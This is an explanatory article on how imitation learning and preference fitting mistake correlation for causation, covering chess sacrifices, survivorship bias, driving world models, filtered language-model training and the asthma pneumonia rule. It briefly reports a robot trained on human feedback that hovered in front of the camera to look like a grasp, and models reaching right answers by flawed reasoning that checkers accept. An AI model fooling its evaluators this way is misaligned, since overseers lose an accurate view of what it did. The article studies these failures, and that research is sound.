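# How learning from expert demonstrations can teach AI the wrong lessons about what causes success

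## How AI learns from experts, and three ways it can mistake causes

Learning from demonstrations is a family of machine learning methods in which engineers collect records of skilled people doing a task and train a system on them, instead of writing rules for the task or a formula that scores success at it. Each record, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations with the action the expert took in each. Driving systems, robot arms and game-playing programs have learned this way. Chatbots learn from answers that people write for them and from people's choices between two answers.

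Learning from demonstrations is appealing because people can often do a task they cannot specify. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game in which a program earned points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. OpenAI proposed learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly all human players try to complete the course, so a program that imitated them would too.

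That argument depends on the imitator drawing the right lesson from the record. A record shows what the expert did and sometimes the outcome, but seldom why the expert acted or what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. A system can therefore fit the record closely and still be wrong about either.

### A queen sacrifice in numbers

Suppose a chess program learns from a library of grandmaster games. The queen is the strongest piece, and a player who loses it for little in return usually loses the game. Occasionally, though, a grandmaster sacrifices the queen because doing so forces a win, so in the library the side that sacrifices its queen nearly always wins. The program learns this pattern and, when it plays its own games, gives its queen away at the first opportunity.

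Suppose the library holds 1,000 positions, each from a different game, in which a queen sacrifice is possible. In 20 of them, the sacrifice wins by force, meaning the opponent has no defence against correct play. The grandmasters sacrifice the queen only in those 20 games and win 19 of them, missing the win in the other because of a later mistake. In the remaining 980, they keep the queen and win half. A simple count gives a win rate of 95% with the sacrifice and 50% without it, an apparent gain of 45 percentage points.

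The count doesn't show how often a sacrifice would have won in the other 980 positions, because nobody tried one there. Suppose it would have won 5% of those games, the ones in which the opponent blundered in return. Suppose also that a grandmaster who kept the queen in the 20 special positions would have won half of those games.

| Kind of position | Number | Win rate with the sacrifice | Win rate without it |
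|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice wins by force | 20 | 95% | 50% |
| All others | 980 | 5% (never tried) | 50% |

Out of 1,000 games, a program that never sacrifices wins 500. The grandmasters, who know when to sacrifice, win 509, so the real benefit of the sacrifice is nine games. A program that learns the crude lesson "sacrifices win" and sacrifices everywhere wins 19 games of the first kind and 49 of the second, for a total of 68, which is 432 fewer than if it never sacrificed.

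The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two win rates apart. P(win | sacrifice) is the share of wins among games in which a player chose to sacrifice. P(win | do(sacrifice)) is the share of wins if somebody stepped in and made the sacrifice in every position, whatever the player thought of it. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention. With the numbers above:

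P(win | sacrifice) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

P(win | do(sacrifice)) = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068

Both lines use the same win rates for the two kinds of position, 0.95 and 0.05, but weight them differently. Grandmasters sacrifice only in favourable positions, so those positions get a weight of 1. An intervention applies sacrifices to positions as they arise, and only 2% of those positions are favourable, so they get a weight of 0.02.

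The 5% in this calculation is an assumption about chess and doesn't come from the library. Without it, we can conclude from the library only that P(win | do(sacrifice)) is between 1.9%, if every untried sacrifice loses, and 99.9%, if every one wins. A library a thousand times larger, with 20,000 sacrifices and 19,000 wins, would leave that range just as wide. In *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, Garry Kasparov (2017) recalls that programmers tried learning from examples with chess machines in the 1980s, and he blames the poor results on too little data and too little computing power to sift it. That explanation is right for many patterns, but not for this one, as long as the extra games come from players who choose their sacrifices in the same way.

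Real chess resembles the constructed case to the extent that the sacrifices in a library are sound, which a chess engine can help to judge. Maharaj and Polson (2021) used Stockfish, a leading engine, to evaluate the queen sacrifices of former world champion Anatoly Karpov. If such analysis shows that nearly all of a player's sacrifices are sound, a library of that player's games comes close to meeting the assumption that experts sacrifice only when it works. Mikhail Tal, another world champion, was famous for sacrifices that later analysis refuted, so an AI trained on his games would learn a somewhat different lesson.

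The mix of games in the library matters even more when it includes weaker players. Suppose the library also includes 180 club games in which a player loses the queen by oversight and still wins 9 of them. The combined record then shows 200 lost queens and 28 wins, a rate of 14%, and a program that learned from it would guard its queen. This may be partly why learned chess programs do not throw queens away in practice. *DeepChess* (2017) presents a neural network that learned from positions in won and lost games to compare two positions and pick the more promising one. It learned the ordinary values of the pieces and, in a few illustrative positions, preferred the same positional sacrifices that grandmasters had played. A few examples are weak evidence of understanding, but they do show that the queen blunder is not inevitable. The 14% still depends on how many club players are in the record,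 so it is no better than the 95% as a measure of whether sacrifices work.

### Copying the expert, and scoring what the expert prefers

The program in the example learned what correlates with winning, but much learning from experts aims to reproduce what the expert does. A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the recorded observation. Given a record of observations o and actions a, training adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(a | o) over the whole record. The sum increases when the policy assigns a higher probability to the expert's move, whether or not the expert won.

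One example is Maia, a chess project that researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell University and Microsoft Research started in 2020. According to Science Focus' *AI has dominated chess for 25 years*, the program learned from millions of online human games by trying to predict the human move in every position. It is meant to play as people do, including their mistakes. A perfect clone of the grandmasters in the earlier example would sacrifice in the 20 right positions and nowhere else, without having to learn that sacrifices win.

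In preference fitting the raw material is a person's choice between two options, such as two chatbot answers or two video clips of a robot. The aim is a reward model, a learned function that gives each option a score, and developers then train the system to produce high-scoring behaviour. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

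P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of options A and B. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is one point higher, A's chance rises to 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Chess ratings use the same curve to predict which player will win. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

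Suppose people compare pairs of grandmaster games, one with a queen sacrifice and one without, and judge the game with the sacrifice to be better played 95 times in 100. Suppose also that the reward model registers only whether a player gave up the queen. The best fit then awards the sacrifice ln(95/5), or about 2.9 points, in any position. This score fits the comparisons very well, but a program trained to maximize it will give up its queen whenever it can. Real reward models take in many more features, but the formula alone doesn't separate features that earned people's approval from features that merely accompanied it.

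Another family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from an expert's actions what reward the expert is pursuing. All of these methods raise two questions that are easy to confuse, namely what caused the expert's action and what effect it had. Cloning depends on identifying the causes correctly. A clone that ties the sacrifice to the wrong feature of the board will sacrifice at the wrong time, however good the original decisions were. A program that ranks moves by their results must instead estimate the effects of each move, which it can misjudge even with a complete account of how grandmasters think.

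Preference fitting can fail on either question. DeepMind (2020) describes a simulated robot that was trained on a grasping task using human feedback. The robot hovered between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person watching. The picture on the screen caused the approval, and the reward model could not distinguish that picture from an object held in the gripper.

### Selection on outcomes, hidden confounders and reverse causation

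Three mistakes about causes recur in this kind of learning. They can occur together, but they arise in different ways and need different fixes.

Selection on outcomes means keeping or dropping a record because of how the attempt ended. In arrows:

sacrifice → result → place in the record

Suppose club players try 200 speculative queen sacrifices in a year and win 40 of those games. If a magazine prints only the 40 wins, its readers see a success rate of 100%, and they would see the same rate if only three sacrifices had worked. The grandmaster library doesn't have this flaw, because it includes the sacrifice that lost. Developers who train a system only on its successful attempts introduce the flaw deliberately, sometimes for good reasons.

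A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences two recorded quantities. It creates a link between them over and above any effect that one has on the other. In the library the factor is whether the position contains a forced win:

forced win available → sacrifice

forced win available → victory

When a grandmaster sees a forced win, the game record includes the moves but not what the grandmaster saw. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) distinguishes a sacrifice from a blunder by what the player knows. A player making a sacrifice knows that the opponent can take the piece and has a plan for what follows, while a player who fails to notice has blundered. The two moves may look the same on the board, and the list of moves doesn't record what the player knew.

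A chess record contains the whole position, so a forced win can in principle be worked out from it. A learner may still miss the win, because the decisive detail may be small and far from the queen. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* examines a game by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop.

According to that 2023 paper, the idea was possible only because a bishop move four turns earlier had drawn a black pawn forward and left a weakness behind it. A learner that registers the missing queen but overlooks the pawn has the same problem as one whose record never included the pawn.

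In reverse causation the supposed effect is really the cause. Suppose the library also lists how long each player thought before each move. A grandmaster who spots a queen sacrifice will typically check it for a long time before playing it:

intention to sacrifice → long think

A cloned policy that receives the clock times as input may reverse cause and effect and treat a long think as a reason to sacrifice. Similarly, a driving system whose input includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes can learn to treat the light as a reason to brake. Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy or reward model relies on features that accompany the expert's choice but do not cause it.

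### Why a good test score can hide all of this

The standard check in machine learning is held-out accuracy. Developers set aside part of the record, train the system on the rest, and measure how well it predicts the part they set aside. This catches a system that has only memorised its examples, but it does not reliably catch causal mistakes, because both parts come from the same source. If the magazine prints only wins, the held-out issues contain only wins. Grandmasters in the held-out games still sacrifice only when they see a forced win, and they still think for a long time first. A policy that sacrifices after every long think could therefore score perfectly on the held-out games.

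The score is even less informative about rare decisions. A policy that never gives up the queen agrees with the grandmasters in 980 of the 1,000 positions, so it is 98% accurate without having learned anything about sacrifices.

Problems arise under distribution shift, when the trained system meets situations that differ from those in its training data. The shift can come from outside, as when a driving system moves to a new city, or from the system's own actions. The program that sacrifices its queen everywhere creates positions where it has no queen and no compensation, which are almost absent from grandmaster games. Small errors also lead to unfamiliar positions, but more slowly. If a cloned policy has a 1% chance on each move of playing something no grandmaster would, it has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 40 moves, and from then on the grandmaster games are a weaker guide.

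A closed-loop test exposes such failures because the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. For the chess program, this means playing whole games instead of predicting moves in old ones. The clock-reading policy would fail quickly because it would now be reading its own clock, and a delay caused by a slow computer could make it lose its queen.

Playing whole games is still not enough if the games resemble the training too closely. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. It learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, and the reward was correct. During training, an expert visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent did well by following it. When the researchers substituted a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it even as penalties mounted. Shah, Varma and colleagues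 (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skill in a new situation but applies it to a goal that nobody intended. The agent had chosen its own moves throughout training, so every training run was already a closed loop. The mistake became visible only when the researchers intervened to change the expert's route, which broke the link between following the expert and visiting the spheres in the correct order.

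## Keeping only the successes

Developers often delete failed attempts from a training record on purpose, so that the system won't copy them. This is selection on outcomes, and it changes what the record shows about risk. Suppose each attempt involves one choice of action and then succeeds or fails. Bayes' rule gives the share of each action among the attempts that pass the filter:

P(action | success) = P(action) × P(success | action) / P(success)

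When only successes are kept, an action's share of the filtered record depends on how often people tried it and how often it worked, regardless of how bad the failures were. A bet that usually wins a little but occasionally ruins the player leaves many small wins in that record, and a policy cloned from it will place the bet.

### A gamble that passes the filter

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) give a small example in *You Can't Count on Luck*. An agent chooses once among three actions, and the training data comes from a policy that picks each action a third of the time. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its other rewards must average −6. The third action's reward also varies, but is never exactly 1.

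Take 300 attempts, 100 of each action, and keep only those that paid 1. All 100 safe choices pass, along with 50 of the gambles. A policy cloned from these 150 examples gambles a third of the time, and its average payoff is:

(1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) = −0.17

The safe action alone would have earned 1 every time. With 300 million attempts, the filter would keep 100 million safe choices and 50 million gambles, so the policy would be the same.

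Paster and colleagues were criticising return-conditioned learning, which keeps every attempt. Developers label each attempt with its return, the total reward it earned, and train a policy to predict the action from the situation and the return. When they use the policy, they ask for a high return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021. Asking it for a return of 1 has the same effect as filtering for attempts that returned 1, so it gambles too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem that, where chance matters, asking for a high return favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average.

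This flaw did not show up in early tests because they used simulated walking robots and Atari games, which involve almost no randomness. A sequence of actions that worked once in them will work again.

Paster and colleagues prove when the method is safe. Suppose a policy remembers the whole history of an attempt and copies exactly what the original policy did in the attempts that reached some goal. The policy will reach that goal every time if and only if knowing that an attempt reached it reveals nothing further about how the environment behaved during the attempt. "Finish with 1" fails this condition because knowing that a gambler finished with 1 reveals that the bet won. An earlier draft of the proof considered only the latest state and action, but other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected version requires the full history.

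### Averaging out the luck

The theorem suggests fixing the problem by labeling each attempt with something that luck can't affect. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, does this in three stages.

1. A neural network sorts the attempts into clusters. It earns credit if the cluster label helps a second network predict the agent's actions, so the clusters reflect how the agent played. It pays a penalty if the label helps a third network predict what the environment does next. A cluster for "gambled and won" would give away the result of the bet, so the penalty pushes winning and losing gambles into the same cluster.
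2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster. A gamble that happened to pay 1 now carries a label of −2.5.
3. A policy learns to predict the action from the situation and this average. In use, developers ask it for a high average.

ESPER's second stage can't calculate the average without the losing gambles, so ESPER can't repair a record if someone has already deleted the failures.

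The researchers compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it left the rightmost column unblocked 20% of the time. Half of the training games came from a near-perfect player and half from one that put every piece in the rightmost column. Both players won some games, but only near-perfect play wins reliably. The paper reports two scores for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in its results table and at most 0.2 in its text. The lower score is probably correct, because a simpler return-conditioned network scored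 0.24.

The researchers also varied the amount of data for the game 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Increasing the data from 5% to all five million frames did not improve the return-conditioned policy, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested return.

These games were small, and ESPER has weaknesses. It needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings. On the gambling task, Conservative Q-Learning did just as well without clustering. Later work has combined return conditioning with value learning. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), for example, learned estimates of action values guide the target return given to the policy.

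### Surviving firms and hit singles

Management researchers had described the same problem in people long before. In *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argued that managers learn from a biased sample because they can observe only the firms that survived. He showed that risky practices can look beneficial among survivors even if they are unrelated to performance across all firms.

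Suppose 100 cautious firms each break even. Another 100 firms take a risk, and half of them gain $10 million while the other half lose $10 million. Both groups earn zero on average. If every firm that loses money closes, an observer sees 100 cautious firms earning nothing and 50 risky firms earning $10 million each, and concludes that taking risks is profitable.

A policy cloned from all 150 survivors would still be cautious two-thirds of the time. But if the observer keeps only the firms that made a profit, every remaining example is risky. Developers might tighten a filter this way to improve their data, and they would lose the cautious examples first.

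Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell came to the idea after hearing a seminar speaker describe successful serial entrepreneurs as people who persisted through early failures and won support from sceptics. Denrell reflected that anyone would need the same traits to fail spectacularly. People do not seem to correct for this on their own. One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* reports an experiment in which participants read about successful company founders who were either graduates or dropouts, then bet on which group would do better. Of those who read about graduates, 87% bet on graduates, compared with 32% of those who read about dropouts.

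The most successful people can be less able than those just below them, as well as luckier than they look. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which this happens. In the model, performance depends on ability and on how strongly early success leads to further success, as when a popular song gets more airplay. People differ more in the strength of this feedback than in ability, so an extreme result is a sign of strong feedback acting on early luck. Those who perform slightly below the top have the highest average ability.

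Pop music fits the pattern. An analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008 found that after acts had a top-20 hit, their next single was predicted to reach only about number 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between number 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single.

Selection can still work well if luck is drawn anew each time. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates 50 firms, each with high or low skill. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. When each firm draws its luck once and keeps it, and extreme luck is fairly common, the share of skilled firms rises at first and then falls back towards the starting 50%. Firms that have survived 100 periods are then less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20. When firms draw new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms keeps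 rising. For learning from demonstrations, this suggests choosing experts who have succeeded many times under varied conditions rather than those with one spectacular result.

### Driving models that rarely imagine a crash

A record can lack failures even if nobody deletes them. Most driving data comes from competent drivers on ordinary roads, who usually resolve dangerous situations before they become crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examines the effect on world models, which take a camera image and a planned path for the car and generate a short video predicting what will happen next. A driving system can use these videos to compare paths before choosing one.

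The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings that ended in a crash. They gave each model an image from shortly before the crash and the path the car took. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively. In most of the other scenes, the generated car left its given path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

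The researchers then trained their own model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and footage from a collection of accident videos. It generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. A model could reach that figure by generating crashes in every scene, so they also tested theirs on footage without crashes. On uneventful clips from the accident collection, it wrongly generated a collision 8% of the time, compared with 2% for each of the existing models. On ordinary driving footage from another dataset, no model generated a collision more than 1% of the time.

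The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos, because the new model's training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that showed other road users. The uneventful clips do rule out one simple explanation, that the model had learned to associate the look of accident footage with crashes. But even a low false-alarm rate could be a nuisance on the road. If one moment in 10,000 leads to a crash, a model that predicts 86% of crashes and has a 1% false-alarm rate will raise more than 100 false alarms for each crash it correctly predicts.

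Better predictions also led to better choices. The researchers collected 200 simulated scenes in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. Choosing between the paths using Vista's predictions gave an average driving score of 0.637, while using the new model's predictions gave 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959.

They also recorded six trials in a research van, with a human driver and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model favoured braking at all 30 decision points, while Vista favoured it at nine. Before the crossing, Vista was right every time and the new model was right 90% of the time, favouring braking too early in three cases. Neither model was driving the van, so this was not a closed-loop test. The new model takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video, which is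 far too slow for driving.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Language model developers filter for success on a large scale. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and developers train on those with the correct final answer. Unlike a casino bet, writing a word always has the same effect, which is to add that word to the text. But an attempt can still succeed by luck, because a program that compares final answers will also pass an attempt that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Training on that attempt reinforces steps that may fail on the next problem.

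*FAPO* (2025) reports that 20–40% of correct answers across several models came from flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flaws in one model's output into six types. One type is the "miracle step", where the solution jumps to a correct result that the earlier steps don't support.

Harder problems make the filter less reliable. Let α be the chance that an attempt is sound and ε the chance that the checker passes an unsound one. Among the attempts that pass, the unsound share is:

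(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

Suppose ε is 5%. If the model solves a problem properly half the time, about 5% of the passing attempts are unsound. If it solves the problem properly only 5% of the time, nearly half are.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Mining or Synthesis?*, where human experts re-examined answers that had passed an automatic check. The experts judged 28% of the passing answers to be false positives when the model had needed two attempts to pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Language models acting as judges caught far fewer, 24% and 13% in the hardest group.

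More attempts per problem do not necessarily produce better training data. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on pairs of passing and failing attempts. The model averaged 21.7 on five mathematics tests when trained with two attempts per problem and 20.7 with sixteen, even though sixteen attempts yielded three times as many training pairs.

*FAPO* found that flawed successes help a model improve quickly early in training, when it can rarely produce a sound solution, but hold it back later. Discarding them all from the start could therefore slow learning.

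### What failed attempts can add

Failed attempts contain information that successes lack. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* points out that a model may get a problem wrong in many different ways or give nearly the same wrong answer each time. Giving nearly the same wrong answer suggests a persistent misconception, which developers won't see if they keep only the correct answers.

Rao and colleagues turned failures into training examples. When both of a model's attempts at a problem failed, they showed the model one failed attempt with the right answer and asked it to correct the reasoning. They then removed the answer from the corrected version and kept the reasoning only if it led the model back to the right answer. The Llama model trained this way averaged 22.2, half a point more than with two plain attempts per problem, but scores varied by about that much between runs. The method more clearly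 saved computation, using about a fifth as much as the sixteen-attempt version.

Some language models act as agents, carrying out tasks by clicking, typing commands or calling other software. Ding (2026) reports in *AgentHER* that developers routinely discard agents' failed runs, even though these are often the majority. Ding instead gives each failed run a new goal that it did achieve. If an agent was asked for the cheapest laptop but found the lightest one, the run can serve as a demonstration of finding the lightest laptop. Human raters judged about 97% of the new goals on web tasks to be correct.

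A correct label doesn't remove the selection effect, because the new goal still depends on how the run ended. If the agent found the lightest laptop by chance, the relabelled run is a lucky success of the kind Paster and colleagues warned about.

Some runs marked as failures actually succeeded. *Terminal-World* (2026) found that suppressing failed runs made its command-line agents worse. Four language models then reviewed 300 runs marked as failed and judged, by majority vote, that 68% had completed the task. The true share may be lower, since the judges in the mathematics study missed many faulty answers. Still, keeping failures may help partly because it recovers successes that a strict checker had rejected.

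The value of a failure also depends on what the system is learning. A policy that imitates every recorded action will imitate the mistakes, but a world model learns what follows from each action, so it needs examples of bad actions and their results. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) therefore keeps failed runs when training a model to predict the outcomes of an agent's actions, much as the Wisconsin researchers added crashes. *RMSWeb* (2026) takes a middle course for web agents. It fine-tunes on successful runs only, then compares successful and failed runs of the same task to find the step where they diverge, and concentrates further training there.

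Filtering whole runs also ignores mistakes inside the successful ones. An agent may issue five invalid commands and then finish the task, and a filter that checks only the result keeps all five. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that errors left in an agent's history lower its chance of completing the rest of a task. It proposes adding a training signal based on the share of the agent's software calls that were valid, which distinguishes successful runs with few invalid calls from those with many.

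### When filtering is sound

Filtering remains popular because it often works. *Co-PatcheR* (2025), which presents a set of small models that repair software, found that training on wrong answers hurt performance, although other researchers had reported that wrong answers were useful in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that a small model has already seen plenty of mathematics and mainly needs to learn the form of an argument, but has seen little software repair and needs correct content. In *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025), web agents that consulted notes from past runs did somewhat better when the notes came only from successes, possibly because the failed runs suggested misleading actions.

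Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Consider one situation in which the original policy chooses action a with probability π(a) and then succeeds with probability Q(a). Let V be its overall success rate, the average of Q(a). By Bayes' rule, a policy that imitates only the successes chooses a with probability π(a)Q(a)/V. Its success rate is then:

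Σ π(a)Q(a)² / V = V + Var(Q) / V

Var(Q) is the variance of the success rate across the original policy's actions. A variance can't be negative, so imitating successes can't lower the success rate. Russo proves that this also holds for tasks with many steps, including tasks that involve chance.

The improvement can be tiny. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, tried equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%. When filtering fails this way, it barely changes the policy, and developers can detect that without running new tests.

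This result is consistent with the gambling example, where the clone loses money on average. If success means being paid exactly 1, the original policy succeeds 50% of the time and the clone 83% of the time, as the formula predicts. The clone loses money because this definition of success ignores the size of the losses. Russo warns that developers run this risk when they turn a numerical reward into a pass mark. A higher pass mark can change the policy more, but the change may favour passing over what the developers want.

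The proof also assumes that the imitator has all the information on which the original policy based its choices. In the library of 1,000 chess positions described earlier, the grandmasters sacrificed the queen only when it won by force, and they won 50.9% of their games. A program that can't distinguish those positions from the others, but sacrifices as often as the grandmasters did (2% of the time), would win 49.1% of its games. If developers first removed every game that the grandmasters lost, 19 of the remaining 509 games, or 3.7%, would include a sacrifice. A program trained on those games would sacrifice more often, still without distinguishing the positions where it works, and would win only 48.4%.

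## Experts who know more than the learner

A program that copies how often experts do something, without seeing what tells them when to do it, can do worse than one that never tries. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example from driving. Drones filming a motorway record the position and speed of every car but not the tail lights, which drivers watch on the car ahead. The light affects both what a driver does and whether it was the right thing to do:

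tail light → driver's action

tail light → score

That makes the light a hidden confounder. A simplified version of the problem has two traffic situations, two possible actions, and a light that is on or off at random. The right action depends on both the traffic and the light. A driver who sees both is right every time and scores 1. In the footage, however, each action follows each traffic situation half the time, so a perfect clone chooses at random and scores 0.5, no matter how much footage it learns from.

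### What the expert sees, and what nobody sees

Other hidden factors are invisible to the expert as well. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, illustrate the difference with airline tickets. Pricing experts know about seasons and events that the dataset omits, and they set their profit margins accordingly. Operating costs also move the final price, but the experts don't know those costs when they set the margin. In symbols:

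recorded action = π(situation, what the expert sees) + noise

Here π is the expert's policy. A learner should try to recover the seasons, because they are reasons for the expert's choice, and filter out the costs, which are not.

Cloning picks up random changes to the experts' actions if those changes last from one decision to the next. Suppose the experts want to charge $200 every day, but costs randomly add or subtract $20, and each change lasts two days. After a $220 day, there is an even chance that the price stays at $220 for a second day. Otherwise a new random change applies, and the price averages $200. The next day's price therefore averages $210 overall. A clone that sees only yesterday's price learns to charge $210 after $220, although the experts never intended to. When the clone sets prices itself, cost changes are still added to the price it chooses, so it partly counts them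 twice.

### The asthma rule

Medical records can hide an expert's knowledge in another way, because doctors act on what they know and change the outcome. In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

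The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The main path was:

asthma → intensive care → survival

Asthma led to intensive care, but the model's inputs described only the patient and not the treatment, so the model attributed the benefit of the treatment to the asthma. Strictly speaking, intensive care is a step between asthma and survival rather than a common cause of both, but omitting it causes a similar error.

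Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die under the usual intensive care and that 25% would die if doctors sent them home. A model trained on the hospital's records would estimate P(death | asthma) = 5%. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 25%, but it can't estimate this from the records if doctors never sent such patients home. Testing the model on held-out asthma patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because they received intensive care too.

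The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk, where chance would score 0.5. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight, scored 0.77. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers still chose it because they could see its weight for asthma and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they had no good way to find any other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

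Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 patients in the same project. It learned the same asthma pattern and also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The researchers suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care.

Deleting the asthma term only partly repairs the model. The model then gives a patient with asthma the same score as an otherwise identical patient, even though the asthma patient's risk without hospital care is much higher. Someone has to supply the right number from medical knowledge, since withholding care to measure it would be unethical. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the original model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths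 under the care patients actually receive, and the model does that correctly.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

An expert's hidden knowledge causes a further problem when a model takes its own earlier actions as input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Researchers then train a sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the items before it, on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

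Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. If the prize is equally likely to be in either box, the model learns:

P(a = 1) = 1/2

P(prize | a = 1) = 1

Both are correct predictions about the expert. Now the model has to open a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks at random, as P(a) recommends, and gets box 1. If it then updates on this pick as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

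P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model now predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked, and it would have done the same had it picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because that location caused it, but the location had no effect on the model's choice.

The fix is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice of box. The choice then says nothing about the location:

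P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The model can still learn from the effects of its action, such as what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it took the action.

Over repeated choices, self-delusion can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues consider a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. When the expert pulls arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is best rather than any other given arm rise sixfold. If the arm then fails to pay, those odds fall to a third of their new value. A model that treats its own pulls like the expert's therefore doubles the odds on arm 3 after pulling it and losing. Starting from 20%, its probability that arm 3 is best rises to 33%, when the loss should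 lower it to 8%.

The researchers ran each version three times for twenty rounds. The model that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs, while the model that treated them as interventions found the best arm in all three. Three runs is a very small sample, but the arithmetic explains the result.

The return-conditioned policies described earlier make the same mistake when they treat the return a user asks for as evidence of good luck. Chatbots can make it too, because their own sentences appear in the same text as the user's and can look as if an informed person wrote them. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues more broadly that, in most cases, being able to predict a capable expert doesn't make a model a comparably capable agent.

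The fix requires knowing which hidden factors drove the expert. A model can learn to treat its actions as interventions if an expert who knows the hidden facts can tell it during training what the right action would have been. Ortega and colleagues call learning this from fixed recordings alone an open problem. Even a dataset of every possible sequence would not be enough, because two recordings that begin with the same action may come from different hidden situations.

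### When a clone can match the expert anyway

Missing information doesn't always matter. If the learner sees everything that the expert used, cloning works, given enough data. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general condition for a single decision, which they call the π-backdoor criterion. It starts from a graph of what causes what. Erase the arrows that leave the action, so that any remaining link between action and score comes from something other than the action's effects. Then look for a set of factors Z that the learner can observe before acting and that makes the action and the score independent in this reduced graph:

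(score ⊥ action | Z)

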